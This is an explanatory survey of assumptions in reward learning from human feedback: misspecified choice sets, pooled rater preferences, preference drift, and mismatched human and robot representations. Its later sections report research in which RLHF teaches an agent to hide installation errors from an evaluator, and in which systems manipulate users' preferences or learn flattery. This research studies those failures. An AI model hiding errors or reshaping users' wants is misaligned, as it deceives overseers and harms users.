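| In both sets | Larger than the person's | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Larger than the person's | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example of how a large loss can happen, the person could only choose between two long routes through lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed the person had chosen from a set in which every other route was shorter and had less lava. It concluded that the person liked long journeys and lava, when in fact the person disliked both.

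Freedman and colleagues also prove that some of these errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and each set is equally likely to be the true one while the robot assumes the other. The robot's loss in one case equals its gain in the other, so its expected loss is zero, although any particular robot can still lose. The researchers tentatively advise designers to assume a large set, which makes the worst kind of error less likely, though their evidence comes from randomly generated sets in small grids.

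When a user compares two clips, the learner has little need to guess what each clip is being judged against, because both are on the screen. But if a user marks a single clip as good or bad, the learner has to guess the user's standard, and a strict user and a lenient one may give different labels despite having the same tastes.

### Answering in order to teach

The designer also has to decide whether people choose what they like or what would teach the learner most. Milli and Dragan (2019) call the first kind of person literal and the second pedagogic. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* examines what happens when the learner assumes the wrong kind.

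Suppose a robot knows that a woman either likes only tea or likes tea and juice equally. If she likes both and is literal, she picks each half the time. If she likes both and is pedagogic, she picks juice, because that rules out the possibility that she likes only tea. Now suppose she picks tea. A robot that assumes she is literal doubles the odds that she likes only tea. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic becomes certain of it, and if she is actually literal and likes both, it will never offer her juice. Wrongly assuming she is literal does less harm in this example. The robot still learns that she likes both if she picks juice, and is only less confident than it could be if she picks tea.

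Comparison labels may depend on what raters think the labels will be used for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a machine, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm. A designer who takes such answers literally would learn how people want the machine to behave, which may be the goal, but would be wrong about what the raters would choose themselves.

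### Whose preferences the reward represents

Most reward models learn from the pooled labels of many people, with no record of who gave which label. The rater's identity is then hidden context, which is information that affects the label but isn't available to the model. Even if every rater is perfectly consistent, the pooled labels may not follow a Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data compare every pair equally often, and each person always answers according to their ranking, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C:

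| Comparison | Share who prefer the first answer | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to B, but the model predicts the reverse. This isn't a shortage of data, because the shares in the table are exact. At the best fit, the probabilities that the model gives an answer of beating each of the others must add up to the shares that it actually wins:

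Σ P_model(i preferred to k) = Σ P_data(i preferred to k),

where both sums run over the other answers k. The sum on the right is the Borda count, a score from voting theory. It is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Since a higher reward always means a higher sum on the left, the fitted rewards must rank the answers by Borda count. According to Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, it was Siththaranjan and colleagues who showed in 2024 that reward modelling follows this voting rule.

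The rule conflicts with several axioms of social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. One axiom requires an answer to come first if more than half of the people rank it first. Another, Condorcet consistency, requires the same of any answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. A meets both conditions, but the fitted reward puts B first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that broad generalisations of the Bradley–Terry model also fail basic axioms, so the problem isn't specific to the logistic formula.

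It is debatable whether B is the wrong winner. B might be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. The rankings don't show how strongly people feel. If B wins, the majority loses little if they like B almost as much as A, but a lot if they find B nearly as bad as C. A more serious objection is that, as with IPO, the winner can depend on which other answers the data include. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%, but including C makes B the winner, even though everyone ranks C below B.

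### Whether the right ranking is enough

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) defend reward models by arguing that they only need order consistency, which means ranking answers in the same order as the true reward. The models don't need to predict how often people prefer one answer to another. If a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, any reward with the correct order will select the same answer. The Bradley–Terry model is then one of several ways to learn the order. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, which is to train an ordinary classifier to predict from an answer alone whether it won its comparison.

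More than 12,000 runs compared a classifier with the Bradley–Terry model, using six language models and two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each test generated 500 answers to a prompt and selected the one that the learned reward scored highest. The classifier generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Asking for comparisons between answers to different prompts also helped, mainly because two answers to the same prompt are often too similar for a comparison to be informative.

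These runs are good evidence that the Bradley–Terry objective isn't essential, but they don't address the problem of pooled preferences. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model both to label the comparisons and to judge the learned rewards. They added errors to the labels with a logistic formula, so that the chance of a correct label rose with the difference in score. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient, so the labels satisfied the assumption that the classifier was supposed to make unnecessary. Because every label came from a single reward, a correct order always existed, whereas no single order is correct for everyone in the example with two groups of raters.

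Knowing the order of outcomes is also not enough for every use of a reward. When outcomes are random, the best action can depend on the size of the rewards. In Knox and colleagues' choice between a safe and a risky action, changing the prize from 9 to 11 keeps the order of outcomes the same but changes the best action. In RLHF with a KL penalty, the size of the differences matters even without randomness in the environment. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy at τ = 1 gives the better one a probability of 73%. Changing the rewards to 0 and 10 preserves the order but raises that probability to more than 99.99%.

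### When each pair has only one label

Xiao and colleagues offer another defence, based on how developers collect labels. Paying two people to judge the same pair doubles the cost, so each pair often gets only one label. The recorded share of labels favouring an answer in a pair is then either 0 or 100%, and the answer's Borda count is the number of comparisons it won. An answer that beats all the others has the most wins, so the fitted reward ranks it first, as Condorcet consistency requires. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains why RLHF works well despite failing the axioms in general.

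However, the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may not reflect the majority. In the example above, suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons, and so comes first, 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B always beats C and has a 40% chance of beating A, so B comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the fitted rewards are all equal. The reward model therefore ranks the minority's favourite first more often than the majority's, even though it is consistent with its data every time.

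If one person judges all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%. InstructGPT's labellers followed a procedure of this kind, each ranking between four and nine answers to a prompt. But a reward model has to generalise across prompts, so it may partly average the preferences of labellers who judged similar answers to other prompts, which would bring back the problem of pooled shares.

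Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", because it comes from saving money on labels. For data with several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. In the example, A would then beat both others and come first. Voting this way satisfies the majority axioms, but it discards the size of the majority and gives the 40% no influence on the winner.

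Another option is to learn more than one reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort users into a fixed number of groups according to their labels, then learn a reward and train a policy for each group. With two groups in the example, the majority could get A and the minority B. In simulated locomotion tasks with few and noisy labels, the method did better than a single shared policy on three measures of overall welfare. It also did better than learning a separate reward for each person, because it pools the labels of users in the same group. The method requires a record of which labels came from the same user, and it assumes that users fall into a small number of groups with similar preferences. The company deploying the robots chooses the number of groups, and may prefer to keep it low because each additional policy needs its own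 safety checks.

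## The assumption that preferences and teachers do not change

Pooling labels can mix the preferences of different people, and it can also mix one person's preferences from different times. Most reward learning assumes stationarity, which means that all the feedback comes from one reward function and one feedback model. For pieces of feedback y₁ to yₙ, the learner computes

P(y₁, …, yₙ | R) = P(y₁ | R) × P(y₂ | R) × … × P(yₙ | R),

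with the same R and the same rule P in every factor, so it makes no difference when the person gave each label. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, objects that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

### Four ways stationarity fails

The woman who orders tea every morning could break the assumption in four ways:

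- Her wants change. She goes off tea and starts to prefer coffee, so R itself is different.
- She is still learning. She is new to the café and tries everything before she knows what she likes. R stays the same, but her orders don't reflect it yet.
- Her standard drifts. She rates each cup as good or bad, and after visiting a better café she rates the same tea as bad. She still prefers it to coffee.
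- The system changes her wants. A machine adds a little more sugar each day until she no longer enjoys plain tea.

Her orders alone may not show which of these has happened, yet each calls for a different response. If her taste has changed, her old orders are out of date. If she was still exploring, they never showed her taste. If only her standard has drifted, her old comparisons are still good evidence but her old ratings are not. And if the machine changed her taste, it is unclear whether her new orders should count.

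### How much real labels drift

There are few measurements of drift in real labelling. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used RLHF datasets. They found some repeats in a smaller dataset, PRISM, where one annotator rated an exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

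Repeated labels can differ without any drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with fixed preferences who picks the better answer 80% of the time would also repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement was higher for strong preferences (74%) than for slight ones (59%), as the model predicts. Disagreement that grows with the time between labels, or choices that shift in one direction, would be better evidence of drift.

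For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, most often when the choice was hard. Some comparisons were repeated within a single session, so that figure includes ordinary noise. But when the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but not a change caused by fatigue, and that it can't tell which has occurred from choices alone.

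The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% of all the votes studied, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same visitor, identified by network address, so a changing audience can't be the whole explanation. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

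A simple model can explain both results. Suppose a visitor votes "both are bad" when the better answer falls below some threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. Raising the threshold produces more "both are bad" votes without changing which answer is better. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether thresholds rose or people noticed more flaws. Their data also contain no text, so they could control for the prompts only through labels such as language and difficulty.

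For reward learning, this suggests that comparisons stay reliable for longer than ratings. Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were for "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although Chen and colleagues estimated that the average model at the end would have scored 78% against the average model at the start. A reward model trained on those votes as if the standard were fixed would miss most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift from each model's results by estimating it from votes on other unchanged models, which lowered the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The voters were volunteers, so the standards of paid labellers with written instructions may drift less. Paid labellers' standards may also drift within a shift, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for this.

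### Discounting old comparisons

One way to handle changes in people's preferences is to give recent labels more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. Non-stationary DPO multiplies each comparison's term in the training loss by γ raised to the power of the comparison's age, so the newest comparison has a weight of 1. Here γ discounts older comparisons rather than future rewards, as it does in a return. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

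Suppose there are 100 comparisons of the same two answers, one per day. For 80 days the rater prefers A 73% of the time, and for the last 20 days the rater prefers B 73% of the time. The table shows what a learner would infer on average:

| Weighting | Weighted share for B | Inferred advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| All equal (γ = 1) | 36% | −0.57 |
| γ = 0.95 | 57% | 0.27 |
| γ = 0.9 | 67% | 0.73 |
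| True value at the end | 73% | 1 |

Stronger discounting brings the estimate closer to the current preference but uses less of the data. At γ = 0.95, the 100 comparisons carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones, and at γ = 0.9, about as much as 19. The best choice of γ depends on how fast preferences change. Son and colleagues' theorem sets γ using a limit on the total drift, and it requires that the designer know this limit and have labels from every time step. For a fixed amount of drift, halving the theorem's error bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times as many for standard methods that assume preferences stay fixed.

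The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and Son and colleagues constructed all the drift. In one dataset, they gradually blended survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, while methods that ignored time managed about 55%. In another dataset, they gave each comparison a random date and labelled it with one reward model before a chosen date and a different one afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, non-stationary DPO outperformed ordinary methods by as much as 20 points. Adding the date to the prompt, which might have let ordinary DPO learn the change, made little difference.

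These results show that discounting works when preferences change a lot and the newest labels are the right ones. In the experiment with two reward models, non-stationary DPO did no better than ordinary DPO when the switch reversed 70% or fewer of the labels. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study changed at most about 20% of their answers, and some of those changes were noise. For a third dataset, Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that used the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. Without drift, the method matched ordinary DPO, so discounting may do little harm when preferences are stable. But it would favour a tired rater's answers over the same rater's earlier, more careful ones.

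### Inferring rewards from someone who is still learning

A reward learner that assumes a person's behavior is stationary can infer the wrong preferences even when those preferences never change. Suppose a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, pays 1 on average from one lever and 0 from the other. Someone who doesn't know this yet pulls each lever five times in ten. A learner using a Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers a reward difference of log(5/5) = 0, which means that the person doesn't care which lever they pull.

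Suppose the person then works out the payouts and pulls the better lever 73 times in the next 100. The pooled count of 78 to 32 gives an estimated difference of 0.89. With 1,000 pulls at that rate instead of 100, the estimate would be 0.98. The early pulls have little lasting effect on the estimate here because the person finishes learning and then makes mistakes at a steady rate.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves a general version of this. It assumes that the person follows a Boltzmann rule based on their current estimates of the rewards, and that the total error in those estimates grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. As in the example, the method treats the person's choice frequencies so far as Boltzmann probabilities and infers the rewards from them. If the person's total error grows like √T, so does the total error in the inferred rewards, apart from a logarithmic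 factor, as long as no option's chance of being chosen gets too close to zero. The average error per step therefore shrinks to zero. The observer must know β but not how the person updates their estimates.

The paper's other model of the learner assumes only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. An observer can then guess that the best lever is whichever one the person pulled last. If payouts lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds the person's own by at most 1. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that lever is. Someone who only pulls the first lever has no regret whether the second pays nothing or the same as the first. The person who pulls the better lever 73% of the time doesn't fit this model, because they keep losing 0.27 per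 pull, but those mistakes reveal the size of the difference.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead try to recover what the person believes about the levers at each moment. They assume that the person pulls lever a with probability

qₐ = v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ),

where μₐ is the payout the person expects, σₐ is their uncertainty about it, v is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can solve this for the believed difference:

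μ₁ − μ₂ = σ₁·v⁻¹(q₁) − σ₂·v⁻¹(q₂).

After five pulls of each lever the uncertainties are equal, so if the person is choosing evenly, the inferred difference is 0. The levers do differ, but 0 correctly describes what the person believes, because they have no idea yet which is better. If they instead pull the first lever with a probability of 70%, v is the cumulative normal curve, and the prior and the payout noise both have a variance of 1, the believed difference is 0.43 after five pulls of each lever. After 50 pulls of each it is only 0.15, because a person with less uncertainty needs a smaller difference to favour one lever. A Boltzmann reading with β = 1 would give 0.85 in both cases.

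This method requires the observer to know much more about the learning rule. The observer needs v, the person's prior uncertainty, the payout noise and a good estimate of the choice probabilities at every step. One pull doesn't reveal those probabilities, so in one simulation the learner kept them fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 pulls, which is hard to imagine a person doing. Petriconi and colleagues allow for a learner that follows the rule only approximately, though this adds an error term.

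The estimates also become unreliable once the learner settles on a lever. With the normal curve, mistaking a probability of 50% for 51% changes v⁻¹ by about 0.03, but mistaking 1% for 2% changes it by 0.27. Petriconi and colleagues therefore estimate differences only while the learner is still exploring.

A teacher who knows exactly what they want can also become a worse teacher over time. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study people who choose which comparisons to show a robot based on what they think it already knows. In simulations, a teacher with a perfect picture of the robot's knowledge needed about half as many rounds as a robot choosing its own questions. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, much of that picture became outdated and some of the advantage disappeared. The lessons they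 repeated were still correct but wasted time. Mirenzi and Admoni had the robot show teachers a comparison chosen to correct their picture of its knowledge. In a study with 101 people and a simulated second teacher, this brought the robot's final reward closer to the true one than teaching without such messages did.

### When the system changes what people want

The changes described so far happen independently of the system that is learning the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to systems that can cause the change. The person has a state of mind θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change both θ and the state of the environment, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ.

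In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The original Bob gives each showing a reward of −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further showing a reward of 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, the returns over three steps are:

| Whose rewards count | Show theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 0 |
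| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |

A system that maximises either of the first two totals would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement maximise something like the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare standard RLHF for language models to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have changed their minds. Training could then reward flattery or hiding information.

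Counting only the original rewards works for Bob but not for everyone. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way, and retraining it on his new feedback might not help, because he would keep asking for more of the same. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Maximising his original reward means pushing him into that life and keeping him there, so this objective can also change what a person wants.

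Shortening the system's planning horizon is only a partial remedy. A system that plans one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob if it counts his rewards as they are at each step. But it might choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Under the most cautious objective that still allows influence, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's example, only doing nothing meets this condition. The examples are small, and their rewards were chosen to create a conflict. They show what an ideal optimiser would do, but not how often trained systems behave this way.

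The examples show why more data about Bob would not settle which of his rewards should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome. If the system were encouraging Bob to take up exercise, which he dreads now but would come to love, the table would be the same, but many people would want the later Bob's rewards to count.

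## The assumption that human and machine see and represent the same state

Someone with a fixed reward function can still mislead a learner if the two represent the state differently. The formulas so far use s for both the state the person judges and the state to which the machine assigns a reward. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. Neither the person nor the robot sees the full state of the world. The person has observations o_H, from eyes and ears, and the robot has observations o_R, from its sensors. Each reduces these to the features that matter for the task, φ_H(o_H) and φ_R(o_R). The person's feedback reflects a reward on φ_H(o_H), but the robot fits a reward on φ_R(o_R). Even if the features match, the person and the robot may have different models of how the world works.

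An example of each mismatch:

- Observations. In a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré describe in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave it positive feedback.
- Features. A woman pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot can represent its distance from the table but not its distance from her, so it changes how close it moves to the table.
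- Beliefs about how the world works. A supervisor wants a robot to press the switch that leads to a safe state, but has mixed up the two switches and rewards the wrong one.

### Features the robot does not have

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied such pushes on a real robot arm. The robot plans the path with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of features. After a push, the usual method changes the weights θ by

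θ′ = θ − α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)),

where ξ_R is the planned path, ξ_H is the same path bent by the push, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose height above the table starts with a weight of 0, and the woman's push happens to lower the path by a total of 5. With α = 0.1, the weight becomes 0.5. Height now counts as a cost, so the arm stays closer to the table for the rest of the task.

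Tracking uncertainty about θ doesn't prevent this. A Bayesian learner compares candidate weights with one another, and some candidate always fits best, even if none describes what the person wanted.

The remedy uses the effort in the push. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

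β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. In a simplified arm with two dimensions, take a push with a strength of 4 sideways and 1 down, when a push of 1 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much. Then β̂ = 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. If the sideways part had been only 0.5, β̂ would have been 4. This is the rationality coefficient again, but the robot estimates it separately for each push and treats a low value as a sign that the push concerned something outside its features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used pushes with a known purpose to convert β̂ into a probability of relevance. The robot makes the full update if the push is certainly relevant, none if it is certainly irrelevant, and a partial one in between.

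In a user study, 12 people corrected the robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot had the feature they were correcting, the cup's height or angle, in two of the four tasks and lacked it in the other two. When the feature was missing, the new method brought the features of the arm's path significantly closer to those of the ideal path than the usual update did. When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Ignoring a push protects what the robot has already learned, but the robot still doesn't learn the missing feature.

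The method also assumes that people push efficiently. A clumsy push towards the table may look irrelevant. And if someone pushes the cup straight down to avoid a lamp that the robot can't represent, the push will look like a preference about the table.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues propose measuring how well a robot's features match a person's:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(φ_R).

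The first term finds the linear transformation F that best reconstructs the person's features from the robot's, and adds up the remaining error over all situations. The second penalises a robot with too many features, because the learned reward can depend on irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the right ones in training. The arm with no feature for distance from the person scores badly on the first term. A robot that uses raw camera images may have all the necessary information, but it scores badly on the second. It would need a lot of varied data to learn which parts of the images matter.

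After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu, Peng and colleagues conclude that more structured features give better alignment but require more human effort. The alignment measure is hard to apply because nobody can read φ_H directly. It also depends on units. Measuring a missing feature in centimetres instead of metres makes its error 10,000 times larger, even though the feature is no more important to the person.

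### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Either the human or the machine can lack information that the other has. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where the agent sees the full state and the evaluator does not. This is increasingly common with language models that browse the web or run software, because users don't see much of the work these models do.

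The evaluator sees an observation sequence o, such as a log file, and has a belief B(s|o), which is the probability that the sequence of states s produced it. If G(s) is the true return, the evaluator values the log at

Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s|o)·G(s),

and chooses between logs by the Boltzmann rule, with Ĝ in place of the return. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, it therefore learns G_obs(s) = Ĝ(O(s)), where O(s) is the log that s produces, plus an arbitrary constant. Two sequences with the same log get the same score, however different they are. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs under the policy, instead of J, the average true return.

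Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and an underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). They use the averages of these errors to define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J. It gives up true return and corrects an unduly low impression.

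They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy isn't among those RLHF would select, the selected policy shows at least one of these faults relative to the optimal one. The reason is the identity

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The selected policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the optimal one. The difference between its average errors, E⁺ − E⁻, must therefore be larger, so its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. This argument does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone. The result also applies to DPO.

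In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 and a successful CUDA installation 10. A failed one costs 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error message. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suspicion is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The table shows average returns for two combinations of suspicion and chance of success:

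| Policy | True, 50% success | Apparent, 50% suspicion | True, 10% success | Apparent, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks like a hidden failure. So, in what is called overjustification, RLHF teaches it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

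More suspicion would help in the first case only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. In the second case, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. An evaluator who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid errors would conclude from a log without a success message that the attempt had failed. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. *RLHS* (2025) extends the concern to evaluators who can't predict what will happen later. Someone who rates a chatbot's shopping advice before the goods arrive may not know whether the advice was good, even after reading the whole conversation.

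### Whether a correct model of the evaluator is enough

Lang and colleagues prove that if the learner knows exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity. A change G′ belongs to this set if it comes from some reward function on states and Σ B(s|o)·G′(s) = 0 for every log o. Such a change doesn't alter the evaluator's estimate of any log's return, so it can't affect the labels. If any nonzero change meets both conditions, the comparisons don't determine the return function up to a constant.

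The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their rewards. The true rewards, 10 in each case, then fit the labels no better than 20 with suppression and 0 without it. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would hide errors even though the model of the evaluator was correct.

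In another example, an agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy package. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. The return function is determined here because rewards belong to states, and the other logs give enough information about those states to fix the return from stopping after Python. The value of a silent success can then be calculated from the labels for the silent log. If the evaluator thinks success and stopping are equally likely, and values the silent log at 2.5 more than stopping, success must be worth 5 more than stopping.

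Lang and colleagues tried four settings of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the optimal policy, but a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, since the ambiguity remained. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return if there was no ambiguity to begin with.

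Lang and Forré describe a belief by how strongly the person thinks each feature is present, because specifying the person's probability for every possible sequence of states would be impractical. In the robot-hand case, the learner would record that the evaluator believed the hand was grasping the ball, and would attribute the positive feedback to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. The ambiguity disappears if linear combinations of the evaluator's beliefs can produce every combination of features possible in the environment. If an evaluator always believed equally strongly that the ball was grasped and that it was lifted, the feedback couldn't separate the value of grasping from the value of lifting.

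Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent these beliefs, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this. The learner also needs independent evidence of what the evaluator believed, because positive feedback for hovering is equally consistent with an evaluator who mistook it for grasping and one who likes hovering.

### When the data omit what the expert saw

The person can also see more than the learner. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that B's reward is higher by log 3 (about 1.1) for every patient,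 and treats each use of A as a mistake. A machine that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, including those who needed A.

Missing observations can therefore make people's choices look irrational. Economists often interpret the Boltzmann formula this way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that their models assume people always take the best action but respond to influences the analyst can't see. If these influences follow a particular distribution, the resulting choices are exactly Boltzmann-rational. The standard version also assumes that, given the recorded state, the influences vary independently from one step to the next, which is usually false for something like a patient's blood pressure.

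Benac and colleagues estimate how much data would have to be missing for the experts to have acted almost optimally, without trying to recover that data. Their method first fits one reward to all the recorded data and freezes it. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each trajectory to explain the remaining choices, with a penalty on the size of the adjustments. The average size of the adjustments is the measure of potential missingness.

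In simulated navigation tasks, the size was about 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined one decision, 1.1 when one such fact determined two, and 2.7 when two decisions depended on separate facts. The size therefore increased with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions. In a cancer simulator, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as more of the patient's state was hidden. With intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure, it was 13.7 when the learner knew only the time, 13.6 when the learner also had variables that predicted little, and 5.6 when the learner had everything on record.

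On the full intensive-care records, the adjustments raised the share of matched actions from 63% to 89%. This is weaker evidence, since the method chooses each adjustment to fit the actions it then explains. The measure also depends on trusting the doctors. If they made mistakes or had different habits, the method would count these as missing information, and the intensive-care data can't show whether this happened. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that someone who trusted the records more than the doctors could reasonably prefer the ordinary explanation.

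### When beliefs about the world differ

The supervisor with the two switches might see everything relevant and still give the robot the wrong reward. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a reward as a way to meet a person's expectations about which states the robot should reach or avoid. The person chooses a reward that would meet those expectations if the world worked as the person believes.

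Suppose the supervisor thinks the left switch leads to the safe state, but the right switch actually does. A reward that satisfies the supervisor must favour pressing left, so a robot that maximises it ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that favours pressing right would lead the robot to the safe state, but the supervisor would reject it. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that sometimes no single reward suits both models of the world, so there is no "true" reward for the robot to recover.

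In this example, the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, and the episode ends once the robot reaches either end state. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work in both models. It is therefore important in reward learning to show people outcomes. A supervisor comparing clips that stop when the robot presses a switch would prefer the wrong one, but could correct the mistake if the clips also showed where the robot ended up.

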